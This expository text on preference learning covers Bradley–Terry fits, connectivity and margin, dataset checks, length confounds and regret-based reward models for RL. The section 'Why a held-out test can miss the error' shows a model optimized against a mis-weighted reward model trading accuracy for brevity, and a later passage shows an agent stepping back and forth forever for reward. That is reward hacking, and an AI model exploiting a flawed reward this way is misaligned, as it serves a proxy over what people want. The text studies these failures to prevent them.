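When answers are noisy, Ge and colleagues' method repeats each question and follows the majority, stopping when the vote is too close to call. The bound on the number of questions is then proportional to 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a correct answer at a utility gap of ε/√(d − 1). On the logistic curve, p₀ − ½ is about a quarter of that gap, so the bound grows as 1/ε². Ordinary maximum likelihood also needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² if the pairs are well spread, although Ge and colleagues describe their result as much better than the passive one. Under logistic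 noise, then, the main benefit of choosing the pairs is being able to make sure they are well spread.

The method also requires pairs with exact feature differences, such as (0.375, −0.625). An analyst can specify these for hypothetical patients or cars, but it is hard to write two text answers that differ by exactly these amounts. In practice, developers of language models generate many answers and select pairs from them, so they can only use trade-offs that occur among those answers.

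### What a wrong model converges to

If no set of weights reproduces the true choice probabilities, the choice of pairs affects the estimates even with unlimited data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that a Bradley–Terry fit then converges to the approximation that minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities. This divergence measures mismatch and is zero only when the probabilities are equal. Each pair counts toward the average in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

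Suppose, as in an earlier example, that people pay full attention in dominance pairs but only a fifth as much in trade-offs. With weights of (2, 1), the log-odds are 3 at (1, 1), 2 at (1, 0) and 0.2 at (1, −1). The fitted weights depend on the mixture of pairs, with the two dominance pairs equally common:

| Share of trade-off pairs in the data | Fitted weights | Ratio | Predicted share at (1, −1), truth 55% |
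| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2.00, 1.00) | 2.00 | 73% |
| 2% | (1.91, 1.20) | 1.59 | 67% |
| One third | (1.78, 1.53) | 1.16 | 56% |

Every row in the table shows the result with unlimited data. A rare pair has little influence on the average, so the fitted model may predict it badly. If the model will be used to judge trade-offs, pairs that involve trade-offs need to be common in the data.

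Pukdee and colleagues confirmed the theorem by simulating preferences that no Bradley–Terry model could match. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to the predicted approximation, but the choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average. When a Bradley–Terry model was correct, the error was 2.8 points.

They also show that a Bradley–Terry model fits exactly if the preferred answers come from one source and the rejected answers from another, with the two drawn independently for each prompt. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the first source's probability of producing it and the second's. A developer who always labels a strong model's answer as better than a weak model's would therefore get a perfect fit, even though no person had expressed a preference. The model may not fit data in which someone edits the rejected answer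 to make the preferred one, because the two answers are not independent.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that affect how accurately a fitted model ranks new pairs. The margin is the true utility gap in a pair. Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in testing. For any two candidate scoring functions, we can compute their average squared disagreement about utility gaps in the training pairs, and the same average for the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the training average to the test average across all choices of two candidates.

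Suppose half the test pairs are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1). Training on the same mixture gives a connectivity of 1, while training on (1, 1) and (2, 1) gives 0.07. If the training pairs fail the rank condition but the test pairs don't, connectivity is 0.

In outline, their bound says that for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity),

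where C grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of labels. A large margin helps because a moderate error in the estimated gap does not change which option is ahead.

This is consistent with the case for near-ties, which concerns what we learn from a label, not how easy a test pair is to rank. The constant C includes 1/(p(1 − p)), evaluated at the largest utility gap the model allows, so the guarantee weakens as choices become more lopsided. Pukdee and Balcan (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, find a similar tension when developers generate N answers and pair the best with a rejected one. A larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generating answers is the limiting factor.

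In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how often the rejected answer was a good one. Connectivity peaked at 3.97 but fell to 0.03 when the rejected answers were nearly always poor and to 0.006 when they were nearly always good. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing pairs to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were already large enough.

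They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy is higher with SHP than with the first two datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But accuracy is lower with HH-RLHF than with PKU-SafeRLHF, even though HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity and a slightly larger margin. Four datasets are also too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin from other differences, such as the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test.

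### Checking an existing dataset

An analyst who inherits a dataset can check what its pairs cover before trusting the fitted weights. Suppose it contains 1,000 labels: 600 at (1, 1), 380 at (2, 1) and 20 at (1, −1). The check starts with a table of sign patterns, with each pair turned so that its first non-zero sign is positive:

| Sign pattern | Labels | First option chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
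| (+, +) | 980 | 97% |
| (+, 0) | 0 | – |
| (0, +) | 0 | – |
| (+, −) | 20 | 75% |

With ten features, a full table would have 29,524 rows, so it is easier to count how often the two features in each of the 45 possible pairs favour opposite options. The table should also show how large the differences are and whether the majority ever changes sides within a pattern, since a pattern can be present without including any pair of options near a tie.

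The next check is the smallest eigenvalue of the difference matrix, which is the average of δδᵀ over the dataset. Here the eigenvalue is 0.11, and its eigenvector is roughly (−0.55, 0.83), so the data give the least information about exchanging accuracy for brevity. Because the eigenvalue depends on the units of the features, the analyst should first rescale them, for example by how much they vary in the pairs the model will judge. Pukdee and colleagues do this when they calculate connectivity for linear models. They also point out that a richer class of models can't have higher connectivity than a linear class it contains, so a dataset that fails the linear check will fail for the richer class too.

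*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) recommends the unweighted matrix because, unlike Fisher information, it does not depend on the unknown weights. It also warns that adding parameters to the model can bring the smallest eigenvalue back to zero, so the analyst must repeat the check and may need another round of questions. The unweighted matrix does not account for lopsided answers, but after fitting, the analyst can add the factor p(1 − p) and calculate standard errors. In this dataset, the standard error of w₁ − w₂ is 0.47. It would be 1.38 without the 20 trade-offs, so these 2% of the labels supply most of the information about this difference.

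If each option has a free score, the comparison graph must also be connected. Even in a connected graph, the offset between two groups of options can be poorly estimated. If only one pair links the groups and it has ten labels, the offset has a standard error of at least 0.63, however many labels there are within each group. In datasets of written answers, most answers may appear in only one pair. The graph then consists of thousands of separate pieces, and comparing answers from different pieces relies on shared features.

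The last check is to fit the model without the pairs of one sign pattern, then predict the answers to those pairs. A random test set is a poor substitute because a fifth of this dataset would contain about four trade-offs among 200 pairs, and a model that got them all wrong would lose only two percentage points of accuracy.

Withholding a pattern is a demanding test of the model only if the other pairs yield a precise prediction for it. Here the 980 dominance labels imply that the more accurate answer wins between 15% and 98% of the time at (1, −1), and almost any result would fit that range. With 98,000 labels in the same proportions, the range would be 67% to 78%, so a true share of 55%, as in the example of uneven attention, would show that the model is wrong. If the dataset contains no trade-offs to withhold, the analyst has to collect some.

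## What do reward models inherit from the pairs that people labelled?

To produce preference data for language models, annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, often written by one model or by closely related ones. A developer then trains a reward model on the labels. Even without any filtering, this design leaves out some kinds of pairs, because annotators never compare answers to different prompts and rarely see differences that the models don't produce.

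### What cancels when the prompt is the same

Suppose a reward model's score has one part that depends on the answer and another that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share the second part, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. For example, the model could add 4 points to every answer when the prompt asks for a poem and still predict the same choices between answers to the same prompt.

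This does no harm if the developer only wants the best answer to each prompt, but it matters if the developer compares scores from different prompts. Say two coding answers score 5 and 3, two poems score 1 and 0, and the developer keeps only answers that score at least 2 for further training. The developer then discards both poems. Adding 4 points to each poem's score would fit the labels equally well, but the developer would then keep all four answers. The scale of the scores can also differ between coding and poetry. If annotators judge code with half as much noise as poetry, a model that assumes equal noise will make the gaps between coding answers twice as wide as equally important gaps between poems.

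The comparison graphs for such data have thousands of separate pieces. The MultiPref dataset, which *ResponseRank* uses in its experiments, has 5,323 prompts with about two answers each, so its graph has at least 5,323 pieces. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast this kind of data with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models took part in 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model.

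If one model writes both answers, the pairs also lack variety. If the model ends every answer with an offer of further help, annotators can't show whether they like the offer. Sun and colleagues had a model write ten answers to each prompt and paired the two with middling scores. The answers in these pairs differed in reward about as much as two answers drawn at random, which suggests that the two answers in an ordinary pair are quite similar. Reward models trained on these middling pairs often failed to pick out better answers.

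### How far a neural network can help

A reward model is a neural network that turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates a score from that list. Answers with similar embeddings tend to get similar scores, so a label on one pair also affects the scores of answers that nobody has compared.

This sharing also has to make up for missing choice probabilities. In the earlier examples the analyst knew that people chose an answer 95.3% of the time, but annotators often judge each pair only once, so the network has to estimate the share by pooling similar pairs. *ResponseRank* tested whether information about how strong the preferences were would help. Using agreement among four annotators raised accuracy on the test set RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. The annotators' own ratings of strength raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance, and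 response times did not help.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough labels, a suitable network can recover rewards up to a constant. They assume that the embedding contains everything that affects the reward and that the reward changes smoothly with it. Their bound applies to the average error over pairs like those used in training. If both responses in each training pair answer the same prompt, the bound does not cover comparisons between responses to different prompts.

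Shared features determine the offset between prompts only if the model can't use information about the prompt to add a separate bonus. An embedding normally contains such information. In a linear model, a yes-or-no feature for poetry prompts would have a difference of zero in every pair, so the labels would never move its weight from its starting value, though a penalty could. In a neural network, the same internal numbers often reflect both the prompt and the answer, so learning from differences within prompts also shifts the scores of whole prompts. The network produces some offset between code and poetry, but that offset depends on the network's design and training and hasn't been checked against any label.

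One remedy is to show annotators answers to two different prompts and ask which answer serves its own prompt better. Sun and colleagues simulated such comparisons with two datasets, six language models and 40,000 labels per experiment. They used each trained reward model to select the best of 500 answers to a prompt. Training on pairs from different prompts led to better selections than training on pairs from the same prompt. The advantage shrank when each same-prompt pair contained the best and worst of ten answers, so most of the advantage probably came from larger differences in quality within pairs.

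The experiment gives little evidence on whether the scores share a common scale. The final test compared only answers to the same prompt, where any offset for that prompt cancels. The labels also came from an existing reward model with added noise, and that model's own offsets between prompts may be arbitrary. People might find it hard to say whether a poem answers its prompt better than a program answers a different one.

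### Qualities that rise and fall together

Some differences are missing because one quality usually comes with another. Suppose the features are thoroughness and length in hundreds of words, and longer answers are not necessarily better. If each extra point of thoroughness always takes another 100 words, every feature difference is a multiple of (1, 1), so no pair compares a concise, thorough answer with a long, padded one.

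Let the true weights be 2 for thoroughness and −0.5 for length, so people like detail but mildly dislike extra words. These three sets of weights fit all the data equally well:

| Weights (thoroughness, length) | More thorough and longer, (1, 1) | Padded but no more thorough, (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, −0.5), the truth | 81.8% | 37.8% |
| (1.5, 0) | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| (0, 1.5) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

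The last model rewards only length. It predicts that most people will choose a padded answer, when most would reject it.

Real correlations are weaker, but they still increase the number of labels needed to estimate the weights. When choices are close to even, a correlation of 0.9 between the two differences means the analyst needs about five times as many labels as with uncorrelated differences, and a correlation of 0.99 means about 50 times as many.

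*CoLD* (2025) addresses this problem in models that score each step of a mathematical solution. It notes that nobody can observe the same step with its correctness removed and its length unchanged. Its method trains a second component to absorb the effect of length and penalizes correlation between length and the reward. The method uses the assumption that reward should not correlate with length in place of the missing data. If thoroughness and length were perfectly correlated, as in the example, a reward uncorrelated with length could not reward thoroughness either.

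The people who supply the data can create similar correlations. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that users' goals affect both the prompts they write and the answers they like. For instance, students may ask for explanations and like long answers, while programmers ask for code and like short ones. The labels then don't show whether the preferred length depends on the request or on the person, so the model may misjudge how long an explanation a programmer wants. The paper recommends deliberately varying such factors during data collection instead of relying on the prompts users happen to write.

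### Rewriting answers to separate the qualities

A developer can also create the missing pairs by editing answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model improves a rejected answer or worsens a preferred one on a single quality, while trying to keep everything else the same. The method labels the better version as preferred. In the example above, this would add pairs with δ = (1, 0), so a model that rewarded only length would no longer fit the labels.

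These labels follow from how the pairs were made, so they contain no new information about what people prefer. If the responses in each edited pair differ only in thoroughness, the labels show that thoroughness is good but not how many points of accuracy people would give up for it.

The same method trains the model to ignore superficial qualities by attaching two answers to an unrelated prompt and labelling them a tie. These ties can rule out a model that rewards bullet points in irrelevant answers, but not one that rewards them only in relevant answers. Asking people about the padded answer directly would be more informative. If 37.8% of them choose it, the log-odds are −0.5, which is the true weight of length. With 100 labels, the standard error would be about 0.21.

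*DynaCF* (2026) uses rewriting to measure how much a reward model depends on style. It rewrites the preferred answer to neutralize its formatting, wordiness or tone, and leaves the prompt and the rejected answer unchanged. Then it records how much the gap in scores moves and whether the rejected answer now comes out ahead. Suppose the rewrite cuts 200 words from the preferred answer without losing any content, which changes the feature difference from (1, 1) to (1, −1):

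| Weights | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, −0.5), the truth | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

The test correctly identifies the model that rewards only length, because that model's ranking reverses. But the model that ignores length shows the smallest change, even though people do care about length. The measure counts all sensitivity to style as a fault, and only human labels can show which sensitivity is justified. It also records zero sensitivity when no valid rewrite is available, so an untested pair looks the same as one that passed.

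The reason behind a choice is another source of information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds stated reasons to preferences about simulated robot tasks and uses them to identify which features the reward should depend on. Without reasons, a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy on unfamiliar test pairs was 83% for placing objects but 54% for picking them up, barely better than guessing. The paper reports that reasons still helped when three-quarters of the pairs had none.

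### The cost of the wrong weights

How much harm can the wrong weights do? Let accuracy and brevity each run from 0 to 1, with true weights w = (2/3, 1/3) and learned weights v = (1/3, 2/3). Both sets are positive, so they agree on every dominance pair. To find the largest loss on trade-offs, we can use the linear programme with which Flanigan and Si calculated worst-case regret. Let δ be the features of the truly better option minus those of the option with the higher learned score. The programme is:

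maximize w·δ, subject to v·δ ≤ 0 and −1 ≤ δⱼ ≤ 1 for each feature j.

With these weights, we maximize (2δ₁ + δ₂)/3 while keeping δ₁ + 2δ₂ at or below zero. The solution is δ = (1, −½), where the learned gap is zero and the true gap is ½.

To check that no difference does worse, we can write the true gap as half the learned gap plus half of δ₁:

w·δ = ½(v·δ) + ½δ₁

The learned gap is at most 0 and δ₁ is at most 1, so the true gap is at most ½. The largest utility difference between two options is 1, between having everything and having nothing. A single decision made with the learned weights can therefore lose half the utility range. Flanigan and Si prove that adding options to the decision cannot make the worst case worse.

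On the original scale of 0 to 5, the worst case compares an answer with an accuracy of 5 and a brevity of 0 to one with an accuracy of 0 and a brevity just above 2.5. The learned weights narrowly favour the second answer. But under the original weights of (2, 1), the first answer has a true utility of 10 and the second about 2.5, on a scale from 0 to 15.

If only the direction of choice is informative, dominance pairs leave the whole cone of positive weights open, and the worst-case loss depends on which of them the training happens to select:

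| Learned weights | Worst feature difference | Largest loss, as a share of the range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2/3, 1/3), the truth | None | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (1, −1) | 33% |
| (1/3, 2/3) | (1, −½) | 50% |
| Close to (0, 1) | (1, 0) | Close to 67% |

Typical losses are much smaller. If both features of both options are independent and uniformly distributed, weights of (1/3, 2/3) select the worse option in about 21% of pairs, and the average loss over all pairs is about 2.6% of the range.

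### Why a held-out test can miss the error

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they withheld from training. If the dataset contains only dominance pairs, so does the test set, and the true and learned weights have the same accuracy on it.

A test that scores predicted probabilities can detect a small difference. Weights of (2, 1) and (1, 2) give the same prediction at (1, 1), and at (2, 1) the wrong weights increase the average log loss by only about 0.005.

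Optimization can expose the error because it searches for answers with high scores, including kinds that the annotators never saw. Suppose the language model starts with careless answers and can improve until accuracy and brevity add up to 5. Beyond that point, it can gain on one only by losing on the other. The reward model has learned weights of (1, 2):

| Answer (accuracy, brevity) | Learned score | True utility |
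| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| (1, 4) | 9 | 6 |
| (0, 5) | 10 | 5 |

At first, training improves accuracy or brevity without reducing either, so the learned score and the true utility both rise. Once the answers reach the limit, further training trades accuracy for brevity, and the learned score keeps rising while the true utility falls. The best available answer, (5, 0), has a true utility of 10 but a learned score of only 5.

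A penalty for moving too far from the original language model would limit the damage without correcting the reward model's weights. A better safeguard is to label pairs of answers from the partly trained language model, since these contain the trade-offs that now arise. The connectivity in Pukdee and colleagues' bound can be high for a dataset's held-out pairs but low for the answers that optimization produces.

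### Comparing behaviour over time

When developers train robots or game-playing programs, people often compare short clips of behaviour, called segments. The reward function gives a number to each step, and the aim is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward. In the usual model, the log-odds of preferring one segment to another equal the first segment's summed reward minus the second's.

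Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a segment starts and ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a wall but the segment ends before the crash, while in another segment a car escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher summed reward because it leaves out the crash.

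They propose that people compare regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end)),

where V is the highest total reward available from a given state onwards. With invented numbers, the first car might have V(start) = 0, a summed reward of 0 and V(end) = −100, so its regret is 100. If the second car could not avoid a scrape costing 5, it has V(start) = −5, a summed reward of −5 and V(end) = 0, so its regret is 0. When outcomes are uncertain, the regret model uses the expected value of each action, so a bad decision with a lucky outcome still has regret.

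Knox and colleagues define identifiability in terms of optimal policies. They assume unlimited labels on every pair of segments of a fixed length. A preference model is identifiable if, for any true reward function and any segment length, every reward function that best fits those labels has the same optimal policies as the true one. This is less demanding than recovering the rewards themselves.

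They prove that summed reward fails this test in three situations.

Recovering a preference model from comparisons can fail when choices contain no noise. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10. People who compare summed rewards rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss, whatever the prize is. The risky action is better on average only if the prize exceeds 10, so these rankings don't show which action is better. With logistic noise, the choice probabilities would reveal the prize in principle. People would choose the safe result over the win about 17 times in a million if the prize were 11, and about 123 times in a million if it were 9.

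This failure can also occur without chance. Suppose an agent can stop at once for a reward of −10 or take a two-step route. If each step has a reward of −4, the route totals −8 and is the better choice. If each step has a reward of −6, the route totals −12 and stopping is better. But if people compare single steps, they prefer any step on the route to stopping in both cases.

The summed-reward model also fails when routes can have different lengths, even if choices are noisy. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward changes each step to +1, so the agent now does best by never reaching the goal. Preferences between segments of equal length stay the same, because both segments gain the same amount. The ambiguity arises because people compare only segments of equal length. If they compared a three-step segment with a ten-step one, the added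 rewards would be 6 and 20 and would not cancel.

Finally, single-step segments contain no information about the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A reward of 2 three steps later is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 if the factor is 0.9, but less if it is 0.7. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of preference learning for language models treat a whole answer as a single step. This is harmless if the task ends with that answer, but it can matter in a conversation where one answer affects what happens next.

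### Why regret identifies the best policies

Under the regret model, a majority prefers the segment with less regret, and people split evenly when the segments have equal regret. If people compare all pairs of segments of a given length, their preferences determine the set of optimal policies.

The proof uses the fact that a segment has zero regret if every action in it is optimal and positive regret otherwise. So the optimal segments are exactly those at the top of the preference ranking. Any reward function that fits the unlimited labels produces the same ranking, so it has the same optimal segments. These segments determine which actions are optimal in each state, and a policy is optimal if it uses only those actions. The fitted reward function therefore has the same optimal policies as the one that generated the labels.

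The theorem holds with or without noise, but it requires people to recognize good decisions. It also guarantees the right policy only for the environment in which they made the comparisons. In the gamble above, noise-free regret preferences are the same for prizes of 11 and 20 because the risky action is best in both cases. If the chance of winning later fell to 40%, the risky action would still be best with a prize of 20 but not with a prize of 11.

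### Data from human judges

Knox and colleagues tested the two models with a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, while roads, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. Participants learned the rules, with rewards described as amounts of money, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing people who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

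The average log loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model therefore gave the choices people made a typical probability (geometric mean) of about 57%, and the summed-reward model gave them about 54%, a real but modest difference. When the difference in summed reward was held constant, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

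Both models also learned rewards from the preferences, and these produced nearly optimal policies when the training set was large, but the regret model did so more often when it was small. The summed-reward model depended heavily on the choice of pairs. Without a second batch of pairs selected specifically to help it, it produced a policy worse than acting at random.

The game favoured the regret model in some ways. Participants had practised the task and knew the rewards, whereas an annotator may not know what the best answer to a difficult prompt looks like. But the designers had made the best move hard to work out from most positions, so the model did not depend on perfect judges.

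### Finding every reward that fits

A developer who wants to use a learned reward in a new environment needs more than the best policy for the old one. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) therefore try to identify every reward that predicts preferences between all possible trajectories, or complete courses of behaviour. They call these rewards compatible. A set of comparisons is sufficient if it narrows the possible rewards to exactly the compatible ones.

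In these reward models, a trajectory's utility is assumed to be the sum of the rewards at each stage. With three states, two actions and four stages, each stage has six combinations of state and action, so there are 6⁴ = 1,296 trajectories. If each trajectory's utility could vary independently, every trajectory would have to appear in at least one comparison. With summed rewards, a known logistic curve and exact choice probabilities, 20 comparisons are enough. Five comparisons at each stage link its six combinations in a chain, which determines their rewards up to a constant that affects all trajectories equally.

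If choices are noise-free, the minimum is higher. A designer who must choose all the pairs in advance needs at least 60 comparisons in the worst case, one for each pair of combinations at each stage. If the designer can choose each pair after seeing the earlier answers, sorting the combinations takes at least ten comparisons per stage in the worst case, or 40 in total. Sorting within each stage doesn't show whether a gain at one stage outweighs a loss at another, so comparing whole trajectories again requires trade-off pairs.

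Drago and colleagues also prove that a single missing comparison can cause a large error when choices are noise-free. If any comparison is removed from a sufficient set with no redundant comparisons, the error in a recovered reward can be as large as the whole permitted range for some environment. This is because the remaining answers don't determine which of two trajectories is better, and all the reward could belong to either. The result is a worst case over environments, and it concerns error in the rewards themselves rather than the loss from acting on them.

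### Ambiguities that leave the best policy unchanged

Many rewards that fit the same data also lead to the same behaviour, so developers don't need to resolve every ambiguity. The table applies when there is no discounting and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

| Change to the rewards | Does the best policy stay the same? |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply all of them by 2 | Yes |
| Add a constant to every answer to one prompt | Yes, if answers don't affect which prompts come next |
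| Add a constant to every step | Yes, if all routes have the same number of steps |
| Square them, if all are positive | Yes for picking the best single answer, but not always if outcomes are uncertain or rewards add up over time |
| Change the ratio between two weights | Not in general |

Sun and colleagues use the squaring case to argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly. This is true if the developer generates several answers and picks the one with the highest score, but not if the model has to compare gambles. A safe result worth 2.2 is better than an equal chance of 1 or 3, which averages 2. After squaring, the safe result is worth 4.84 and the gamble averages 5, so the gamble looks better. Multiplying all rewards by 2 also matters if the developer penalizes changes to the language model, because larger rewards can outweigh the penalty for larger changes.

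A developer can even assume the wrong preference model and still get the right policy. Suppose people judge by regret, actions have certain outcomes, and the developer fits summed rewards. Negative regret equals the sum, over the steps of a segment, of

reward + V(next state) − V(current state).

The developer therefore recovers these adjusted rewards up to a constant per step. Along any route to the end of the task, the V terms cancel except for the starting state's value, which is the same for every route, so the adjustment doesn't change which route is best.

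The constant can still cause problems. If each step has a reward of −1, the adjusted reward is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. Adding more than 1 to both lets an agent keep gaining reward by stepping back and forth forever. A developer can avoid this by setting the adjusted reward of the best action to zero, but this is justified only if the developer knows that people judged by regret.

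With several objectives, there may be no single best policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Multiplying one objective's rewards by 2 doesn't change which policies are Pareto optimal, but adding some of one objective's rewards to another's can. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies how such ambiguities affect Pareto optimality when annotators can label two trajectories as incomparable. It also proves that, with several objectives, fitting any model that meets its requirements is a non-convex problem, so a standard algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best.
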